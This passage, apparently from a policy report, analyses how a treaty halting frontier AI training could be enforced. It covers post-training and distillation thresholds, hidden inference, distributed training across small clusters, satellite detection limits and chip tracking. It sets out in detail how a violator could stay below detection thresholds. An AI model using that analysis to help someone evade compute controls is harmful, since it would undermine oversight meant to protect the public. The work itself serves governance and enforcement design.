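Ord also expects the cheap gains to run out. In OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much for inference. Companies could afford large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from almost nothing. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had apparently used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would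 multiply the cost of the whole training run by 5.5.

Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. In one smaller-scale comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. If Ord is even roughly right, a violator could get the first gains from post-training with little compute, but would need a run as conspicuous as pre-training to go far beyond today's best models.

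The MIRI draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is close to the compute needed for that first step, which would be 1% of pre-training if pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP, the figure Ord gives for o3. A developer could therefore turn an ordinary model into something like o1 under the cap, but could not repeat OpenAI's next step, to o3, which took about ten times as much reinforcement learning. Better methods would let the developer go further under the same cap.

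Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant gain in general performance only at about that level. The rule would not have counted o1, at about 1%, or o3, at about 10% on Ord's figures. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have counted a fine-tuned version as a new regulated model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

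A limit on cumulative compute is much stricter, because if the original training counts, any further training, however small, of a model already over the limit is illegal. The EU's AI Act refers to cumulative compute, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover reasoning models. A treaty could state the rule clearly, but inspectors would still have to find the violations. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape registration under the MIRI draft, could do 10^23 FLOP of post-training in about ten weeks.

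Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise from outside, because much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts. In his earlier paper, Ansari cites software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the training.

A company could also move part of the work elsewhere. The AI Futures Project describes a firm that pays another company to generate and grade the attempts, then trains on the resulting data. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The hardwired pause has a similar weakness, because inference-only chips could generate the attempts, so the remaining general-purpose chips would only need to update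 the weights.

### Teaching one model with another

In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model's worked solutions, often including the reasoning behind them, so it does not have to find those solutions by trial and error. Pistillo and Villalobos advise regulators to assume that this reduces training compute by up to about a factor of ten. On that assumption, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

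A distilled model may not learn everything its teacher can do. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably can't be strong general agents, however good their teachers are.

Companies can distil their own models or those of others. OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil. In a worldwide halt, nobody would be training better models to distil, so distillation would mostly help a violator catch up with the best model it could access, which would be dangerous if that model were already dangerous.

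When a model is distilled from another, a limit on each training run would miss the teacher's contribution. Aguirre's cap covers it by including the teacher's training compute, but it is unclear where to stop counting. Text written by large models is now all over the internet, so the rule, applied literally, could make almost any new language model illegal. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a correction that avoids this problem, but it requires the regulator to know that distillation took place. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent way to check whether developers had used distillation to get around a threshold.

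The company that runs the teacher model is better placed to notice distillation because it can see when a customer sends unusually many requests. But a determined customer can spread the requests over many accounts, and if a developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips, no one else can see the requests.

Distillation could help leaders as well as followers if the teacher were the same model with more time to think. Ord explains how this worked for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The model suggested promising moves, and a search procedure called it thousands of times to look ahead, which made it a much stronger player. After this stronger version had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the model to choose the moves the search had chosen. The improved model made the search stronger again, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

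Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that earlier version. The final model played at a professional level even without search.

Ord saw no sign that any company had made this work for language models. The gains might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Every game of Go also has a clear winner, which makes good play much easier to recognize than most kinds of good reasoning.

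If it did work, compute limits would be poorly suited to stopping it, because most of the computation would be inference, which nearly all proposals allow, and each round of training might be small. The MIRI draft's limit on further training would stop the process only if it applied to the total across all rounds, rather than resetting with each new version.

### Whether heavy inference can be hidden

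The main reply to worries about inference, from Barnett, is that dangerous amounts of it might need clusters so large that inspectors already watch them. That depends on how many answers the violator needs and how soon.

A single capable agent needs little hardware. A trillion-weight model fits on sixteen H100s, and a user can run it for longer instead of adding chips. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical AI that can do a demanding software job, but only at a cost of $50,000. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, that buys 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would deliver in 36 days. If costs fell tenfold in a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, the same chips would finish the job in less than four days. An inspector looking for large clusters would miss this work in either case.

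Harder tasks cost more. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises an essay in which Ord suggests that the cost of agents' work may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. A violator of a halt who wanted results well beyond today's would need either many more chips or a lot of time.

Automating AI research would probably take thousands of agents working at once. The number of chips they would need is very uncertain. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If 100,000 chips ran a million copies, a thousand agents would need a hundred chips, which cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. If each agent used a hundred times as much inference, they would need 10,000 chips, costing about $300 million.

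Coordination also increases the compute needed, but by much less. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Anthropic's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. So Barnett's reply works fairly well for large numbers of agents that each think for a long time, but poorly for a thousand ordinary agents.

Even 10,000 chips need not be in one place, because agents can work separately and exchange mostly text, which takes far less bandwidth than pooling changes to a model's weights. Ord mentions a swarm of 1,200 OpenAI agents that were undergoing separate evaluations. A violator could probably run a similar swarm on many small clusters linked by ordinary internet connections.

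The MIRI draft would legally count those clusters as one, because its definition includes chips networked to work on a task together, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Ord expects inference scaling to make data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls less effective for much the same reason. Limits on computing speed would cover only the largest cases, since the caps Miotti and Aguirre propose equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

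Monitoring what models do would catch more, if the operator cooperates. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already record how many reasoning tokens each request uses, so they could flag a customer who buys extreme numbers of them.

However, these records come from the company that runs the model, and Ansari judged none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Tools that would let outsiders check an operator's claims are further away. On his scale, secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer is roughly two to three years off, and cryptographic proofs of the same thing are roughly five to ten years off.

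Heavy inference will also need fewer chips over time. If all the yearly fall in cost that Epoch AI estimates came from using less compute, work that took 10,000 chips at the start of a halt would take between 100 and 400 two years later. The number of chips needed would fall more slowly than this, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and from new frontier models that others can distil. But the AI Futures Project expects people to keep making inference more efficient even under a ban on training, so inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

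## Training spread over many small clusters

The chips in a training run have to exchange a great deal of data, which has kept the largest runs in a few conspicuous places. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train with far less communication. If these methods work at large scale, a developer could exceed a compute limit using many small clusters that inspectors have no reason to visit.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

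Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through what would happen if someone trained DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home internet connections. The model has 671 billion weights, and its developer updated them about 235,000 times. Each site would have to send its proposed changes and receive the combined result, at 32 bits per weight. With a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, this gives:

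2 × 671 × 10^9 weights × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits/s) ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

A single 400-gigabit link, standard in modern data centres, would move the data for an update in under two minutes, and a large cluster uses many such links at once.

Communication also limits the biggest companies. The more chips take part in a run, the more data they must exchange every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, nobody could efficiently complete a run of more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. Frontier companies therefore have their own commercial reasons to reduce communication.

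### How low-communication training works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, using the fast links inside the site.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference captures everything that its copy has learned in the round.
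4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, and each site starts the next round from the result.

In symbols, with M sites, starting weights θ, and θ_m for the weights at site m after its solo training:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

new θ = θ − α × Δ

Here α sets how far the shared model moves. Most versions also carry over part of the previous rounds' movement, which improves the results. If the sites train alone for 100 steps between updates, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they synced after every step.

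Sites can also send less data each time by storing each number with fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to a later update, so little is permanently lost. Later versions of the method send the update in pieces while training continues, so the chips rarely wait.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to estimate how fast the links between sites must be for chips to spend half their time computing. The table gives the results in gigabits per second.

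| Model size | Ordinary training | Exchange every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights | 104.8 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 405 billion weights | 126.5 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 671 billion weights | 323.8 | 49.4 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Even the speeds in the last column are well beyond a home connection, which uploads about 0.06 gigabits a second, so training over the internet needs compression as well. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet in 2026, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which together cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The same savings would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek-V3 example to a little over one, but nobody has shown that they would carry over to a model that large.

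### What it costs in quality

The copies drift apart while they train alone, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Charles and colleagues trained models of different sizes on one to eight copies and compared their loss (their error in predicting unseen text) with that of ordinary training. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher for a model of 35 million weights but 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the largest models, including one of 10 billion weights, did slightly better than with ordinary training. Exchanging updates rarely also harmed large models less.

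That trend is encouraging for anyone who wants to train big models this way, but it comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier and from at most eight copies. Epoch AI finds that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase required another factor of 1.5, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of an ordinary one. That would be expensive, but it would not rule out the approach for a developer who badly wanted to avoid large sites.

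Google has since made the method more robust. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each site works at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system with eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for ordinary training that continues on fewer chips after a failure and adds chips back when they recover. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and models of up to 9 billion weights scored about as well on tests as ordinarily trained ones.

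The system could also combine different generations of chips in one run and add spare chips as they became free. In one experiment, quadrupling the number of chip groups for part of the run cut the training time by 38%. This matters for enforcement because a developer without enough matching new chips could use whatever chips it had. However, the failures were simulated, and the real runs used thousands of chips, not millions.

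### Models trained over the internet

Several start-ups have trained models on machines that belong to different owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such run with a detailed technical account, and compares it with two earlier models, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience. The compute figures assume the usual six operations per weight per token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%.

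| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Consilience (2025) | Covenant-72B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Largest number of sites at once | 14, with 8 H100s each | not reported there | 20, with at least 8 B200s each |
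| Time lost to communication | about 18% | not reported there | about 5.5% |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B is the first of these models to perform about as well as models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6% on MMLU after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as choosing the sensible ending for a short passage. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training data and recipes, which they did not control for. So in 2026, volunteers could train a model roughly as good as one a large company had released three years earlier.

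Pluralis Research split a model of 8 billion weights between machines, so that no participant had to hold all of it. Macrocosmos AI claims in *Orion-100B* to have scaled distributed pre-training to 100 billion weights. It points out that in most earlier efforts every participant had to hold the whole model, so the smallest participant's memory limited the model's size. A participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200 chips, at about $50 an hour.

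Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since many machines can generate attempts separately. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to post-train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, and the network that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they note that the reinforcement learning itself may be the cause.

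### Whether internet training is catching up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

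The latest documented runs suggest a slower pace. Compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than at the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a two-thousandth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, if Astra took 10^27 FLOP, the low end of Fithian's estimate. Two runs are too few to show a trend, and someone may have completed a larger one since March, but there is no sign yet that the gap with the frontier is closing.

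Epoch AI thinks communication won't be the main obstacle, because many combinations of existing methods for reducing it haven't been tested. It is harder to predict how many chips such networks could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and that much AI hardware could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that networks training models over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it expects them not to reach the frontier this decade.

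A halt would change this calculation, because the frontier would stop moving. Starting from Covenant-72B, internet training would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two and a half years if compute grew 20-fold a year, and in nearly five years if it grew fivefold. It would take longer under a working halt, because networks would have trouble getting new chips and could not operate openly. But the MIRI draft's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, only about twice what volunteers have already used.

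A halt would also make long training runs more attractive. At present, a developer who trains for too long gets overtaken by one who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an earlier Epoch AI formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of methods + growth of spending)

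At current growth rates, the limit on the length of a training run is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed hardware improvement to 6% a year, improvement in methods to 50% and spending growth to 3%, the limit would be about two years. Someone breaking a halt could therefore make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer, though each extra month would raise the chance of discovery.

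### Linked data centres and pooled machines

Kryś and colleagues complain that policymakers often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. They use "distributed" only for a single organisation training across its own data centres, and "decentralised" for a community pooling its machines with nobody in charge.

Frontier companies already train models across more than one data centre, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. The main reason is that it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity to one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first.

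Splitting training across a dozen sites barely helps a company hide it. Each site would use around 800 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. Inspectors would have to add up the computing done at linked sites instead of judging each site separately, which they could do if all the sites were declared.

Pooled machines are harder to monitor because each one can be small, but today's networks recruit openly. Covenant-72B ran on a blockchain that recorded at least 70 participants, and inspectors could presumably have joined. Each participant also needed eight B200s, equivalent to about eighteen H100s, and the MIRI draft would require them to declare that much hardware.

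Stopping such a run could be harder than finding it. Kryś and colleagues describe a "no off-switch" problem, in which a network can replace any participant it loses, so there is no operator a government could order to stop. They add that no network has fully reached that point. Covenant-72B, for example, relied on a validator to choose which updates to accept and on one company, Cloudflare, to store and deliver them, and a government could have pressured both.

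A state or wealthy company could violate a halt by training across many small clusters that it owned and ran as one, without having to recruit strangers. Rahman simulated this case and concluded that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using a cluster large enough to require registration, though training would cost more than at a single site. If that is right, limits on the size of unmonitored clusters would not be enough to enforce a halt.

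The conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulation also assumes that the violator has enough good training data, which might be a problem at the largest scales. However, it correctly predicted that Covenant-72B's chips would spend most of their time computing, and the real run went better in several respects than the simulation had assumed.

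Ansari expects that the ability to detect frontier training runs could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale, and cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks that governing AI computing power would require an unrealistic degree of control over all networked computers. Kryś and colleagues disagree, because the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but don't reduce the number they need. A violator who spreads out a run needs more chips than one who doesn't, and has to acquire them. The number of chips therefore matters more, and there is good reason to doubt that distributed training alone could defeat a halt. Distributed training is more worrying when combined with better algorithms, since a violator would then need fewer chips and could also scatter them.

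### What governments could do about it

Rahman rated six responses by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else.

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | very low | very low | medium |
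| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Internet providers could see little of use, because most traffic is encrypted and this kind of training doesn't need unusually large amounts of it. Whistleblowers are more promising, since a run spread over hundreds of places needs many more people to install and maintain the machines than a run in one building. The low rating for whistleblowing against states is understandable, because a government can threaten its own staff.

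The memory limit is the response most specific to distributed training. The MIRI draft originally measured clusters only by computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay under the speed limit and still hold a large model, which reduces the losses from spreading out a run. Rahman therefore proposed adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of sixteen H100s.

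A cluster at that limit can train only a much smaller model than it can run, because training takes roughly fourteen times as much memory per weight in Rahman's simulation. The limit would more than halve the size of the largest model that fits on one unregistered cluster. To reach the same quality, a violator would need about five times as many clusters, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. That wouldn't stop a rich state, but each extra cluster requires another purchase and involves more people who might reveal the project.

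The rule's burden would be light, because research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s stay well below the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The burden may grow as laboratories replace their equipment, because a single ordinary server with eight of the newer B200s already exceeds both the memory limit and the speed limit.

If the memory limit weren't enough, governments could register smaller clusters, the more intrusive remedy that Barnett describes. A registration threshold below eight H100s would cover the standard servers of university departments and small companies, most of which have no interest in frontier training, and inspectors would have many more places to visit. The gain might be modest, because by Epoch AI's extrapolation a violator forced to use eight times as many clusters would need only about 1.5 times the compute, though the smaller memory of each cluster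 would also hinder training.

Restricting research on distributed training, as the MIRI draft proposes, would place some of the burden on companies that want the methods for innocent purposes, such as coping with failed chips, using older hardware and getting around power shortages. A company with a very large cluster might lose about as much efficiency as the gap between Google's 88% and 58%, though nobody could legally use such a cluster for training during a halt.

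A ban on publishing would also come late. Epoch AI reviewed more than a hundred papers for its analysis, and the main methods are already public. But nobody has published a demonstration that they work with hundreds of copies of a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Restrictions could still delay such a demonstration, especially if it needed enough chips for inspectors to notice.

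## Whether the chips can be found and counted

Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so enforcing a halt depends on knowing how many AI chips exist and where they are. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes what is probably the most complete public count, which the research institute Epoch AI compiled from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press coverage.

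### The census

In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of small companies it knew of and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

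Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales of AI chips by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, almost certainly measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Its reference scenario has only 16 million of them running, because it assumes that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. In that scenario, inspectors who counted only working data centres on the first day of a halt would miss about a fifth of the stock.

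Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns the chips, not where they are or who uses them. It counts chips that OpenAI or Anthropic rents as the cloud company's, and its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. Still, a government with legal power over an owner can demand a list of its sites, and there are not many owners to ask. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

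Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 44% of the chips, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. The list covered 86 sites then and has since grown to 99. The five largest hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of everything sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers find sites through news, company announcements, other databases and social media posts, then study satellite images and any building permits they can get. The share they cover almost tripled while the total stock was also growing fast, so the 15% mostly reflected how many sites they had examined so far. The other 56% is not necessarily hard to find either.

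This works best where companies have to file public documents, and most of the sites on the list are American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that presents the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are in China and attributes this to what open sources can verify. Outsiders can still learn a lot about a Chinese site once they know where to look. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws up to 170 megawatts. But that is about 7% of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that the census gave for China, a figure that excludes smuggled chips.

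Most of the unlocated chips outside China probably belong to ordinary companies that would respond to a government inquiry. Outsiders know very roughly how many chips are in China but have located few of them, so American inspectors would depend on Chinese declarations and whatever intelligence agencies can add.

### How small a site inspectors can find

If an owner does not declare a site, inspectors have to look for physical traces. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten identify cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. The table summarises their findings for four sizes of site. The last three rows use the rule that one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second.

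| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | about 100 MW | about 10 MW | about 1 MW | about 100 kW |
| Cooling | larger versions of the same | cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | air-cooled chillers | small units with outdoor condensers |
| Data centres worldwide above this power | no estimate | 335 to 1,325 | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
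| Satellite detection, if nobody hides the site | reliable | mostly reliable | poor | infeasible |
| Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| Time for 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| Time for 10^27 FLOP | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | 320 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has tall cooling towers on the ground beside it. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, and analysts can look for it.

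Standard designs for a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents have no cooling towers. They use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and has the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings. Better cameras do not help much, because drones and aircraft also see only the outside of the building.

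The direct evidence comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite imagery. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and the results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the classifier starts to fail.

Electricity records provide a separate signal, because AI data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137, also run around the clock, as do smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. A search at the 100-kilowatt level would have to sort through millions of ordinary customers. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study measures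 how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

Ansari's example of a distinctive load is the training of BLOOM, a large open model, which took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But that averages 150 kilowatts, which is in the range where Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing to distinguish a data centre from its neighbours.

The methods also differ in how much permission they require. Any country can photograph another from orbit, but flying aircraft over it requires access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires the cooperation of its power companies. Those two methods therefore work much better in countries that have joined a treaty than in countries that have not.

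Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of open sources. It shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable too, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody were, they think inspectors could not rule out facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. They consider this part of their analysis under-investigated.

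How much these limits matter for a halt depends on its compute threshold. A violator would need far more than three years to repeat a run of 10^27 FLOP at a site that satellites usually miss. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would pass the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' example of 10^25 in about four months.

The row for 10^27 is less reassuring if a violator can link many small sites, as Rahman's simulations suggest a rich state could. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart advise governments to focus on tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, which they also think may be hard to detect.

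The limit is also really a limit on power, and the compute that fits under it keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten, so compute per megawatt has grown by roughly 40% a year. If smaller sites follow the same trend, a 10-megawatt building that held 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 20,000 after two years and 60,000 after five. The effect is weaker in China as long as it relies on its own chips. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent, against 0.8 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. At Horinger's ratio, a Chinese site with Huawei chips would reach 10 megawatts with about 5,000 H100-equivalents.

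### Why new chips are easier to follow

A few companies control each step in making new AI chips. The most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to manufacture almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit next to the logic and supply it with data. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the two, with no rival of comparable scale or yield.

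Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this makes the kind of chip tracking in the MIRI draft workable. They also conclude that it would hold up well as the compute needed for a violation falls, because inspectors track each chip individually. Stealing a useful number of chips in transit would become easier, and simpler chips from a small secret factory might eventually be good enough. But they expect such a factory to remain easier to spot than the small data centres that inspectors would already be struggling to find.

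More companies now design AI chips than a few years ago. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's own chips doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents between July and September 2026. The additional designers are a smaller obstacle to counting chips, because inspectors would work in the factories, and the number of designers does not change the number of factories.

China is the main place where AI chip production could become less concentrated. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Its most powerful chip of 2026 performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. The 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce, and no more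 than 6% within the estimate's range of uncertainty.

Much of that output still depends on foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Huawei had stockpiled these parts or smuggled them in. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

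Chinese factories also print coarser circuits. Export controls bar them from buying the most advanced machines, and Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own versions before 2030. Until then, older machines limit how far SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can shrink its circuits. Its latest process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but it does not plan an AI chip built that way until 2030.

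Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's usable supply to be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 but only 11 times in 2028. To get around part of the shortage, Huawei probably uses a slower, cheaper kind of memory in about half of its 2026 chips. A Chinese company already makes this memory in volume, and Huawei intends these chips for the stage of inference that needs memory speed least. Inspectors who tracked only high-bandwidth memory would miss them.

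A 4% share may be commercially negligible, but the absolute number of chips matters more for a halt. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are, on paper, nearly nine times the 100,000 that could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in four months. They probably deliver less in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. One year of Huawei's production would still be enough for several frontier-scale runs, and none of it passes through TSMC's current production lines.

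Chinese production is also concentrated in a few companies, so inspectors could track it just as well if Beijing let them in. If Beijing refused, the United States and its allies could keep Chinese output small but could not track it. The claim that new chips are easy to track therefore depends on China's consent more than it first appears to.

### Exports, legal and smuggled

The American export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a government can control where chips go. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents got there anyway by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute, and about as much as the American developer xAI had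 at the time.

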